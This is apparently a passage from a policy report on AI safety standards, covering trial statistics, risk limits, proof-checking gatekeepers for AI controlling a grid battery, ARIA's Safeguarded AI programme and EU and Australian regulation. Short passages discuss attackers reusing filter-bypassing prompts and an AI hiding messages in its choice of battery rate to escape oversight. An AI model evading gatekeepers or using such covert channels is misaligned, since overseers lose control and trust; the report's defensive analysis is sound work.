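A system that is right 99.999 per cent of the time still fails about 1,000 times in 100 million uses. If all 1,000 failures were false assurances to users that a recalled heater was safe, the earlier assumptions would imply one death.

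The buyer in the worked example would deploy an agent if someone showed that the chance of a serious failure during the contract was 1 per cent. By this calculation, a supplier relying on trials alone would need a record free of serious failures and 300 times as long as the contract, because 3/300 is 1 per cent. For a one-year contract with 200,000 conversations a month, that means 720 million conversations.

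Fifty buyers with similar uses who pooled their records would build up 300 years of experience in six years, provided they all counted failures the same way. A shared standard could define what counts as a failure, which is a good argument for having one, although the supplier will surely have replaced the model long before the six years are over. The buyer will also need other evidence, such as limits on what the agent can do or, for some parts of a system, mathematical proof.

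### Attackers and changing conditions

The 3/n rule also assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a tester produces three million questions by rewording 300 questions 10,000 times each. If the agent tends to get all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which can only show a failure rate below 1 per cent.

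A failure rate measured in ordinary use does not predict how often a system will fail under attack. If one prompt in a million gets past a filter, an ordinary customer will almost never type one, but attackers will find one and reuse it until nearly all their attempts succeed. A standard therefore needs a different measure for attacks, such as how many hours a skilled team takes to get past the filter.

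The older safety standards mostly leave protection against attacks to other documents. According to IEC, the new edition of IEC 61508 addresses malicious action only in its requirements for hazard and risk analysis. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* shows that UL 4600 covers foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, but includes little on information security beyond a general requirement for a security plan. This approach is less suitable for an AI agent that accepts messages from anyone than for an industrial plant whose controls are hard to reach.

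Conditions change even without an attacker. The retailer adds products, customers find new ways to ask for things, and the supplier updates the model. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials goes back to zero after an update, unless the supplier can show that the change doesn't affect the hazard. Zillow lost money because the market that its algorithm priced changed. *Science of Safe AI* notes that in medicine, every new patient may differ from those in the training data. The workshop's participants also criticised research on image recognition for concentrating on small, artificial changes to pictures, when cameras in practice have to work in rain and fog.

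Narrow operating conditions give some protection if the system can detect when it is outside them. A standard could also require tests of this ability, for example by sending the retailer's agent questions it should refuse and counting how many it answers.

### Choosing the limit

Someone has to decide what failure rate to accept, however good the evidence is. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body that is sceptical of new AI rules, compares the risks of AI with what would happen without it.

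The case for setting acceptable risk by comparison with current human performance is strong when AI takes over a task that people already do imperfectly. Suppose the nurses at a clinic overlook 4 per cent of urgent patients and an AI tool would overlook 2 per cent. A standard that allowed at most 1 per cent would prevent the clinic from using the tool, and the clinic would overlook 400 of every 10,000 urgent patients instead of 200.

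Even if the tool does better than current practice on average, it might do worse for patients who speak little English. Comparing only the tool and current practice also leaves out other options, such as hiring another nurse, which might work better than either. And a flaw in a widely used tool affects every clinic that uses it at once. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a fleet of cars with the same faulty decision-making system, which does more harm than one bad driver.

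Some researchers want absolute limits on the risk of catastrophic harms. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set a maximum probability for each type of harm to society, and that developers show that their risk is below it before they develop or deploy a high-risk system. Its illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, one in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The table of limits has no time period and does not specify whether a limit applies to each model or each company. These omissions matter because if the one-in-100,000 limit applied to each model and developers released 100 models a year, the total risk could be about one in 1,000 every year.

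Nobody can run trials of a catastrophe, so a developer would have to estimate its probability in steps. It might put the chance that a capable group tries to use its model for a biological attack at one in 10, the chance that the group defeats the safeguards at one in 100, and the chance that the model's help then makes the difference at one in 100. Multiplying these gives one in 100,000. But a group capable of a biological attack may also be good at defeating safeguards. If its chance of doing so were one in two, the result would be one in 2,000.

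*Affirmative safety* would therefore have developers supply evidence about the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about the company's security and emergency planning. It cites the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle. Hot gas had eroded the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights without causing a disaster, which reassured NASA. Feynman thought this proved nothing, because nobody fully understood the erosion. The paper concedes that, as of 2024, research into the internal workings of AI models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A developer who had to rely on such findings today would still struggle.

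An absolute limit can come from a comparison with existing risks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the risk of death from reactor accidents below 0.1 per cent of certain other risks that Americans already face. Reactor designers also have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. A regulator could likewise allow AI to add only a small fraction to an existing risk, such as that of a pandemic.

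Much of the disagreement is about who should have the burden of proof when evidence is missing. Suppose the limit is one failure in 100,000 and a developer has run 2,000 trials without a failure. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 150 times the limit. With this evidence, the product stays off the market if the developer has to prove it safe, and goes on sale if a regulator has to prove it dangerous. Requiring the regulator to prove danger is reasonable for a refund agent, because mistakes cost little and soon come to light. For irreversible harms, it makes more sense to require the developer to prove safety, even though this may amount to a ban until the evidence improves, which supporters of the rule would presumably accept.

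### General-purpose models

Requirements for a stated use are hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no stated use. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay from the time of GPT-4 by a member of the European working group on AI risk standards, compares language models with cars. Carmakers rate each subsystem by how bad an accident could be, how likely a fault is to cause one and how easily the driver could avoid it, so brakes get stricter requirements than warning lights. The essay argues that nobody can rate a language model this way, because nobody knows everything it can do, it has no separate parts, and people supervise it less and less.

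This argument is convincing for the model but much less so for a system built on it. The retailer knows that its agent can read one customer's orders and issue refunds up to a fixed sum, so it can estimate how much harm a mistake would do without knowing what else the model can do. Carmakers already buy parts from suppliers who do not know which vehicles will use them. The industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier develop a part on stated assumptions about the vehicle, and the carmaker then checks those assumptions. A model developer could likewise state that it has tested the model only for uses in which a person reviews every medical answer.

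The approach works badly for a general assistant that will discuss anything. The drafters of a building standard can break safety down into the strength of beams, the number of fire exits and so on, but an assistant can contribute to almost any harm that words or software can cause. A standard could set limits for the worst of these, such as encouraging suicide or recommending a dangerous dose of a drug, which would be useful but incomplete. It also would not address criminal use, since no developer will list crimes among the intended uses. Capability thresholds are better suited to that problem.

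*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) avoids the difficulty by proposing to authorise deployments instead of models. Saparning describes each deployment by its model, data, permitted actions, human oversight, shutdown controls and intended use, and assesses it for one jurisdiction. The assessment scores it from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. In high-risk uses, every score must reach its own threshold. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach that threshold.

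For example, a hospital's triage tool might score 92, 88, 81, 64 and 95, with a threshold of 70 for each. The authority would refuse it because of the 64 for human control, even though its average is 84. This is sensible, since good records can't make up for a shutdown switch that doesn't work. If the tool passed, the hospital would receive a digitally signed certificate that insurers and regulators could check by computer. The authority could revoke the certificate after an accident or a change in the tool's behaviour.

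The scores are the weak point. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, yet his rule requires a high score, so 100 would have to mean the safest system. More importantly, somebody has to decide whether one wrong answer in 200,000 deserves a 92 or a 64. He leaves the scoring to standardised tests and the thresholds to each jurisdiction. The digital signature proves that nobody has altered the evidence since the decision, but a test that left out the recalled heaters would be signed in the same way as one that included them.

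## Requirements for mathematical proof of safe behaviour

A mathematical proof can cover every case that fits a description, including cases nobody has thought of, whereas a test covers only the cases tried. Some researchers therefore want standards to require proof for critical uses such as running a power grid. The Future of Life Institute's Tier 3 would require it of every system that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Researchers call the general approach guaranteed safe AI.

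Mathematical proof of safe behaviour builds on formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have used this on software for decades, though mostly on small programs. In its HACMS project, the US defence research agency DARPA had skilled attackers try to break into formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the current plan of a British research programme on guaranteed safe AI, reports that the verified parts withstood the attacks. The programme's founders hoped to extend formal verification to AI that acts on the physical world.

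### Three parts and a gatekeeper

A guarantee of this kind needs a specification, a model of the AI's surroundings and a verifier. The specification describes which outcomes are acceptable. It can be a simple limit, such as a maximum voltage, or a limit on a probability. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, Dalrymple (2024) suggests capping the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

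The model is a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings and how its actions affect them. Without one, engineers could prove facts about the AI's output, for instance that it never sends a command above a certain value, but not about how its commands affect a power line.

The verifier checks a proof that the outcome will meet the specification if the model is right. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Similarly, it takes a while to work out which two numbers multiply to give 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 times 97 does. The checking program can therefore be small enough for people to verify thoroughly, even if a large AI system that nobody fully understands searches for the proof.

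A gatekeeper puts these parts between the AI and the equipment. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explains that the AI may do any calculations, but has to submit a proof with each action it proposes. If the proof is valid, the gatekeeper allows the action. Otherwise, a simpler backup controller keeps the equipment running. This controller performs less well but is easier to prove safe.

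Some versions provide only a weaker guarantee. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a system that learns from data how the world might work and uses this to set a cautious upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm. This helps where nobody can write down a reliable model in advance, but the limit depends on how well the system has learned.

### A power line

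Suppose a windy region sends its surplus electricity to a city over one power line, and an AI controls a large battery in the region. The line overheats if it carries too much power, so the specification requires its load to stay at or below 1,000 megawatts (MW) for the next 15 minutes.

The model has one equation:

line load = wind output − local demand + battery discharge

Wind output is now 1,200 MW and local demand is 300 MW. The model assumes only that over the next 15 minutes wind output will stay between 1,130 and 1,260 MW and demand between 280 and 320 MW.

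Electricity prices in the city are high, so the AI proposes to discharge the battery at its full 80 MW. That would bring the load to 980 MW now, within the limit. But if wind output rose to 1,260 MW and demand fell to 280 MW, the load would reach 1,060 MW, over the limit. No valid proof exists, so the gatekeeper rejects the proposal and returns the wind and demand figures as a counterexample. The AI can then try a lower rate.

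| Battery action | Highest load the model allows | Gatekeeper's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge at 80 MW | 1,060 MW | Refuse |
| Discharge at 20 MW | 1,000 MW | Allow |
| No discharge (the fallback) | 980 MW | Already proved safe |

If the AI finds no proof in time, the battery stops discharging. The gatekeeper also checks the grid against the model's assumptions. If wind output reached 1,270 MW, the proof would no longer apply, so the battery would stop and the operator would turn down some wind turbines.

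A person can work out the worst case in this example by hand. Finding a proof for a national grid is far harder, because it has thousands of lines and its operators have to plan hours ahead. Ammann thinks there may be no practical way to prove directly that a neural network controller keeps the grid stable. She hopes that AI can instead find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as the system settles down. For a ball rolling in a bowl, that quantity is its energy. The ball loses energy to friction, so we know it can't climb out over the rim without having to calculate its path. A checker would only have to confirm that the quantity falls from every starting point.

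The gatekeeper's proof can also cover a shorter period. Ammann describes designs in which the proof shows only that the backup controller could still return the system to safety after the AI's next step or two.

### Uses that proof might open

Grid operators already keep a large and costly margin of safety. Because they don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, they keep fossil fuel plants running even when renewable power is plentiful. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at more than £3 billion a year. He argues that AI could use batteries better and respond to faults in milliseconds, which might help prevent failures like the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, in which at least eight people died.

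In his view, AI models are improving quickly enough for this work, and the main obstacle is safety. Tests can't cover every combination of a heatwave, a failed transformer and a sudden loss of solar power. With a proof that covered all of them, operators could use AI where they now exclude it. His 2024 plan extends this to any business that needs reliability, beyond entertainment, media, advertising and sales.

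PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the web page of a project on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, likewise says that a promising AI method is not used in industry because it lacks safety guarantees. The researchers know the field well, but Dalrymple's programme funds them, and they don't cite a grid operator who has promised to use the method once its safety is proved. An operator might also hold back because of old equipment, regulation or doubts about the model.

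### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page said the programme aimed to develop the safety standards that transformational AI needs.

Under the original plan, mathematicians and programmers would build tools for writing specifications and models and for checking proofs. A single institution would receive £18 million to adapt frontier AI systems to help write these models and proofs, and to train controllers that could pass the check. Other teams would apply the results to grids, supply chains, clinical trials or mobile networks. Dalrymple wanted to finish by demonstrating, in at least one narrow field, AI that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness and would be worth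 billions of pounds if fully deployed.

He hoped this would change how countries and companies competed over AI. They might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if proof-backed AI could deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI and could also, within 15 years, protect people against dangerous AI systems.

ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. He thought the programme would probably have rejected every applicant.

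ARIA later also dropped the next round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface. It had assumed that developers might keep the riskiest AI off the open market, but concluded that they had not. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In her plan of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to the tools, puts cybersecurity first, and writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

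Its results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, seven of them closed. A team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models and begun working with industrial partners. The Oxford project has published a method for coordinating many small devices within a network's limits and a study of how AI data centres could help steady a grid's frequency by adjusting their power use. The project's page shows no safety proof for either. ARIA does not appear to have announced any grid or supply chain that runs behind a gatekeeper.

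In December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each product. Dalrymple's favourite candidate in 2025 was a firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Security software is a sensible place to start because engineers can describe a program's surroundings much more precisely than a power grid's, and attackers quickly expose a weak product.

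However, the change leaves the claim about deployment largely untested. The original plan was to get at least one organisation to keep running an AI system with proofs, in order to answer sceptics who thought nobody would use one when ordinary AI was available. Even if many customers bought a verified firewall, that would not show whether a grid operator would let AI control a battery.

### What cheaper proofs change

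Proofs used to take rare experts a lot of time, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system. AI has removed much of this obstacle. In a reply to critics, Ammann reports that the success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 26 to 63 per cent in about a year. In a comment on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Omohundro cited experts' forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI went further than this in 2026, settling famous open problems, some with proofs that a computer can check line by line.

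This helps safety engineers more than most other advances in AI do, because they don't have to trust the AI that finds the proof. A sound checker rejects a false proof even if a careless or hostile model produced it. Companies have begun to sell AI proof search. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports on a London start-up whose AI tool searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

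But proof is only part of the cost. Suppose a grid operator would once have paid $300,000 for a specification, $700,000 for a model of its network and $4 million for the proofs. If AI makes proofs 99 per cent cheaper, the total falls from $5 million to $1.04 million, and the specification and model account for 96 per cent of what remains. Every grid also needs its own model, which the operator has to update whenever enough households install solar panels to change the pattern of demand.

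AI can help with this work too, for example by extracting data from engineering drawings or looking for surprising consequences of a draft specification. But it can't deduce the right answers. Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, the proof about the battery depends on measurements, because somebody has to learn from weather records how far the wind can rise in 15 minutes. Ammann accepts that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

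The specification can be wrong even when every measurement is right. If it only forbids overloading the line, a controller could satisfy it by permanently switching off all the wind turbines, and the city would lose power. In Dalrymple's example of a hasty repair after a failed test, engineers forbid an AI to shut down a power plant when demand is high, and the rule later prevents an emergency shutdown. A written specification could contain the same rule, and the gatekeeper would enforce it without exception.

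### Harm that nobody can specify

Safe behaviour is hardest to prove when it involves language. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody can express them as formulas. A retailer could prove that its customer-service agent never pays a refund above a fixed sum, but it has no formula for "misleading advice". Ammann agrees that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots.

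Programs that don't converse with people raise a similar problem. A reader of Dickson's article points out that engineers can prove a program will do what they want, but not that it won't cause damage elsewhere. For example, a harmless-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program could reach, including faults nobody has discovered yet.

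This is awkward for advocates because one of the dangers they cite is AI that manipulates people. A commenter on Ammann's article asked how anyone could specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. The article proposes restricting what the AI can communicate. If any battery discharge rate from 0 to 20 MW is acceptable, an AI could hide a message in its choice of rate. If the operator instead asks for the highest safe rate, only one answer is correct, and the AI can either give it or decline. This restriction works for a battery but would make conversation impossible.

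### Errors in the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the main paper on guaranteed safe AI, but he doesn't believe its core claims. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that adding a model of the world only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. In the power line example, the modellers might leave out the fact that 100 MW of a neighbouring region's electricity switches to this line when another fails. The gatekeeper would then allow the battery to discharge at 20 MW, and the load could reach 1,100 MW. The line would overheat even though the proof contained no mistake.

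Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as reality stays within its ranges. Engineers who are unsure can widen the ranges, but this can restrict normal operation. If the model allowed for 1,400 MW of wind, the load could reach 1,120 MW even with the battery idle, and the operator would have to turn down the turbines on an ordinary day. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that engineers can find ranges for complex systems that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Whether they can depends on the system, and they are more likely to succeed with a power line than with a crowd of people.

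He also argues that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems too harsh, because the guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions do, and the monitor checks those assumptions. Still, he has a point about the word "guaranteed", which a buyer could easily take to mean that nothing can go wrong.

A standard would have to specify who chooses the ranges of conditions that a proof must cover. A supplier that wrote its own model could assume that wind output never exceeds 1,210 MW and get approval to discharge the battery at 70 MW. Its certificate would look the same as a more careful rival's. It would be safer for the grid operator or a regulator to set the ranges and for every supplier to prove its product safe across them.

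### Whether narrow uses are enough

Hatfield-Dodds also says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro accepts that proofs about such models are unlikely to be practical, so he wants a gatekeeper to check their actions instead. They also disagree about machines that make DNA. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed requiring these machines to prove that their output was safe. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean predicting what any sequence would do in a human body, which he called wildly beyond current science. Omohundro answered that the machine would only have to prove that a sequence was on an approved list drawn up by a biosafety board.

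His answer makes the proposal practical, but only by leaving the hardest judgement to the board. Ammann similarly limits her case to well-understood, non-chaotic fields, such as grids, supply chains and some research processes. She argues that these are worth a great deal, and that the same tools could produce many narrow systems. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when asked whether the method is feasible, and about the dangers of advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. The commenter who asked about human psychology also asked how much economically valuable work the method could cover. That question remains open, because the 5 per cent in Dalrymple's plan was a condition for success rather than an estimate.

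The narrow version may be enough for deployment. A grid operator who wants to use AI for one battery gains from a proof about that battery, even if no one can prove that chatbots are safe. A standard could also require proof for only part of a product. The retailer could prove that its agent can open only the logged-in customer's orders, because database access follows exact rules. It could then use trials to measure how often the agent gives bad advice.

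## The argument that standards would delay deployment or come too early

The case for every requirement described so far, from a risk register to a proof about a battery, depends on a committee being able to write it now and on the benefits exceeding the costs. Sceptics raise three separate objections: nobody yet knows what to require, small firms would pay the most to comply, and the rules would slow only the developers who were already careful.

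Australia's Productivity Commission, in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), estimates that AI will probably raise the country's labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over a decade, although this is very uncertain. If rules delayed the whole gain by a year, output would be about 0.4 per cent lower in each year of that decade. A safety standard would delay only some uses of AI, but the loss could still exceed the harm the standard prevented.

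The commission therefore wants AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It says agencies should first check whether existing law covers a harm. If it doesn't, they should try to amend that law or propose one that applies to any technology. A ban on discriminating against job applicants, for instance, applies whether an employer uses AI or paper forms. Australia's regulator of medicines and medical devices reviewed its legislation in 2025 and found most of it suitable for AI.

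The commission was responding to a 2024 government proposal to make ten voluntary "guardrails" compulsory for high-risk AI. The guardrails were based partly on ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. The commission liked them as voluntary guidance but thought that, as law, they would duplicate existing requirements, such as those for medical devices. The proposal also suggested treating every general-purpose model above an unspecified threshold as high-risk, which might have included ordinary chatbots. The guardrails also regulated processes, so they did not directly prevent harm.

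That last complaint applies to management standards but not to a limit on how often a product fails. The commission accepts that general laws are sometimes inadequate, and gives the example of Australia's design rules for imported cars. It argues mainly against broad, compulsory rules. It leaves room for a narrow standard, such as one for tools that decide which patients to treat first, if a review finds a gap in existing law.

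Many participants in the commission's inquiry replied that AI was developing too fast to wait for such reviews. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025) also warned that delaying safeguards could expose people to significant harm. The government largely sided with the commission and moved away from the compulsory guardrails.

### Requirements written too soon

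A bad standard can be worse than none. Once buyers, insurers and courts rely on it, developers who meet it have little reason to do better, and revising it takes another round of drafts and votes.

Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, studied this problem through 50 interviews with experts on AI standards, asking how well existing standards fit advanced AI and who should fill the gaps. They deliberately chose people in different positions, including drafters at established standards bodies, staff of rival groups such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who use the standards. Drafters know the process best but have an interest in producing more standards.

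To keep the subject manageable, they focused on fairness in large language models. This is a useful test because researchers have studied bias in older AI systems for years. An older system might sort job applicants into "interview" and "reject", so an assessor can count the results. Under a US rule of thumb, there may be discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the ratio is 76 per cent and the tool fails.

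A language model produces text, which is much harder to count. If it writes job references that describe men as brilliant and women as helpful, the 80 per cent rule cannot be applied, because the model has not selected anyone. Drafters wrote many of the existing standards on bias with the older systems in mind, so a developer could follow one faithfully and still sell a model that stereotypes people.

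Countries also disagree about what counts as fair. One interviewee said that using a standard based on the 80 per cent rule would be illegal in Britain under its equality laws. Some of the experts doubted that standards bodies, which settle disputes on technical grounds, were equipped to settle moral ones.

According to the study, an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. A committee that began a three-year project in December 2023 would publish in December 2026, after models had gone from mostly answering questions to carrying out long tasks with tools. Faster procedures exist, but Roberts and Ziosi think they are still slow for AI and allow less scrutiny. Wider participation can slow the work further. Interviewees described newcomers reopening questions that a committee had almost settled.

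The interviews show what informed people think about standards, but they don't measure whether a standard ever delayed a product. Roberts and Ziosi also did not design their single case to represent all of AI. International agreement on fairness may be harder to reach than agreement on, say, how to log an agent's actions.

Roberts and Ziosi still see a role for standards bodies in AI. They say these bodies should write higher-level rules, mostly about processes and management, for "trailing-edge" issues, which are well established. More agile organisations, such as business consortia and government AI safety institutes, should write detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" issues, where methods are still changing. For instance, a standard might require a developer to test for bias before release, while a consortium maintains the test and replaces it when it no longer works for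 newer models.

This is a good answer to the objection that standards go out of date, but it is less useful to a buyer deciding whether to deploy. The buyer would learn least about how often a product fails from the part that standards bodies could write soon. The buyer would also need the detailed test and a limit, which would come from organisations with less formal procedures.

A single product can also involve both settled and unsettled questions. A standard could already restrict which records a retailer's agent can open, even though nobody knows how to guarantee that the agent's advice is sound. Drafters could give the less certain requirements an expiry date, so that a weak one would lapse unless the committee renewed it. Early requirements can be useful, but somebody pays for each correction, as American power companies did when new wiring rules made their stock obsolete.

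### What compliance costs a small firm

Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a firm's size. If an assessment costs $60,000, that is 0.1 per cent of annual sales for a software supplier with sales of $60 million, and 10 per cent for one with sales of $600,000. The smaller firm may leave the market or never enter it, leaving buyers with fewer products to choose from.

The Productivity Commission supports this argument with evidence from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In a 2018 survey, firms with at least 5,000 employees reported spending more than $3 million on average to comply. For a firm with 5,000 employees, $3 million would be $600 an employee. If a ten-person firm paid a lawyer and a consultant $30,000, it would spend $3,000 an employee. The commission cites another survey in which smaller firms did bear a proportionally higher burden.

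Small firms are also less able to influence the requirements. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said these firms were among the groups missing from standards committees because taking part requires so much time and money. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, and a start-up could run out of savings before then.

Without a standard, a small supplier also has to spend money answering a separate questionnaire from each large customer. If each one takes $5,000 of staff time, the supplier with the $60,000 assessment breaks even at 12 customers, provided they all accept the certificate instead. An established small firm could gain, but a new one with three customers would lose $45,000. A cheaper assessment for products that can do little harm would help, as would letting firms pay in stages as they grow.

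Exempting small firms altogether works less well. A triage tool that overlooks a patient does the same harm whatever the size of its supplier, and a clinic would still need evidence before buying it. The EU has nevertheless extended some of the AI Act's relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, partly so that firms don't face the full rules as soon as they stop qualifying as small.

Most small firms buy AI instead of making it, and they might gain more from standards than firms that make it. In early 2025, 82 per cent of Australian firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33 per cent of those with fewer than five. Australia had no general AI law, so such a law can't explain the gap. Very small firms may lack the expertise to judge AI products, in which case a reliable certificate would help. They may also have less use for AI, and the adoption figures don't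 show which explanation is right.

### Careful developers and careless ones

A voluntary standard may slow only the companies careful enough to follow it. Suppose two firms have triage tools ready to sell. One spends six months testing its tool against a standard, while the other immediately signs contracts with clinics that don't ask about testing. By the time the careful firm finishes, its rival has the customers and the money to develop the next version, so the standard has made the market less safe.

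Some evidence suggests that many companies would ignore a standard. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported low adoption of international AI standards, with exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001. Companies also face a confusing number of similar documents from standards bodies, consortia and governments, and can choose whichever is most convenient. In some industries, a few dominant buyers make their suppliers comply. AI developers sell models to almost every industry, so fewer buyers have that power over them.

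A compulsory standard applies to more companies but can have a similar effect when it first applies. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system already on the EU market when the rules begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling identical ones without certification. A developer that hurries to sell before the deadline avoids costs that a developer still testing will have to pay. This advantage may not last long for AI products, since suppliers often want to replace the model, which could end the exemption.

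The usual reply is that a standard gives buyers and regulators a way to penalise carelessness. If the clinics' insurer covers only tools that have passed the tests, the firm that skipped them loses its sales. Regulators can also act against one company without stopping the others. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The state said Cruise's vehicles were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. Without separate permits and conditions for each company, the state might have had to stop all robotaxis or none.

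This reply works where someone controls access to the market, as California does with its roads, but it is weaker for a model that anyone can download. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, so a standard that held back one company's closed model could have all the drawbacks of a delay and provide little of the protection.

### Europe's late standards

Companies may also wait because they expect a standard but don't know what it will require. The Productivity Commission heard this from several firms. An Australian technology industry group said a "wait-and-see" effect was discouraging investment. MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know when the proposed guardrails might come and who in a supply chain would carry the legal risk. Montu, a healthcare company, reported hesitancy because guidelines and liability were unclear. It feared excessive rules but thought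 the absence of clear regulation also created risks. These complaints support clear rules as much as no rules.

The largest example of this problem is in the EU. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards to explain how providers of high-risk systems should manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include tools that rank job applicants, as well as AI safety components in regulated products. The standards were due more than a year before most of the duties began.

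| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for the standards |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes without them |
| August 2025 | A second deadline passes |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules, and CEN and CENELEC announce their first standard, on quality management |
| October 2026 | That standard becomes a harmonised standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants |
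| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the European Union's requirements for the listed uses by 16 months, from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products by a year. The preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment systems. Lawmakers thought keeping the original date could greatly increase the cost of complying.

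CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality management standard as part of a broader suite. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, about 41 months after the Commission's request. Later that month, the European Parliament reported that the other standards were still in development. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to the Code of Practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

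The order in which the standards appeared fits Roberts and Ziosi's distinction. The first covered quality management, an old subject with well-known methods. A single standard is weak evidence for a general rule, but sceptics can fairly say that Europe's experts produced no harmonised standard for accuracy or robustness despite having a legal mandate and more than three years.

It is harder to show that the delay kept AI off the market. The late standards delayed the regulation, and because the high-risk duties had not begun, companies could go on selling their systems without meeting them. Some companies may have held back because they couldn't tell what they would have to do, but neither the new regulation nor the Parliament's account estimates how many did.

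The Commission originally proposed to start the rules once it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Companies would then have had at most six or twelve months, depending on the type of system, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Without a confirmation, the rules would still have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the dates now in the law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's plan could have started the rules sooner, but it would also have given companies on the drafting committees a reason to work slowly, which the fixed dates remove. But as under the Commission's plan, the rules will begin in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are late again.

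Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought itself time. If she is right, finishing the standards would clarify excessive duties but not reduce them. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports on the Commission's October proposals to speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies more say. These aims may conflict if, as some of the Oxford interviewees said, newcomers slow committees down.

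### American releases without published criteria

The United States took a different course in 2026. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading AI models for up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

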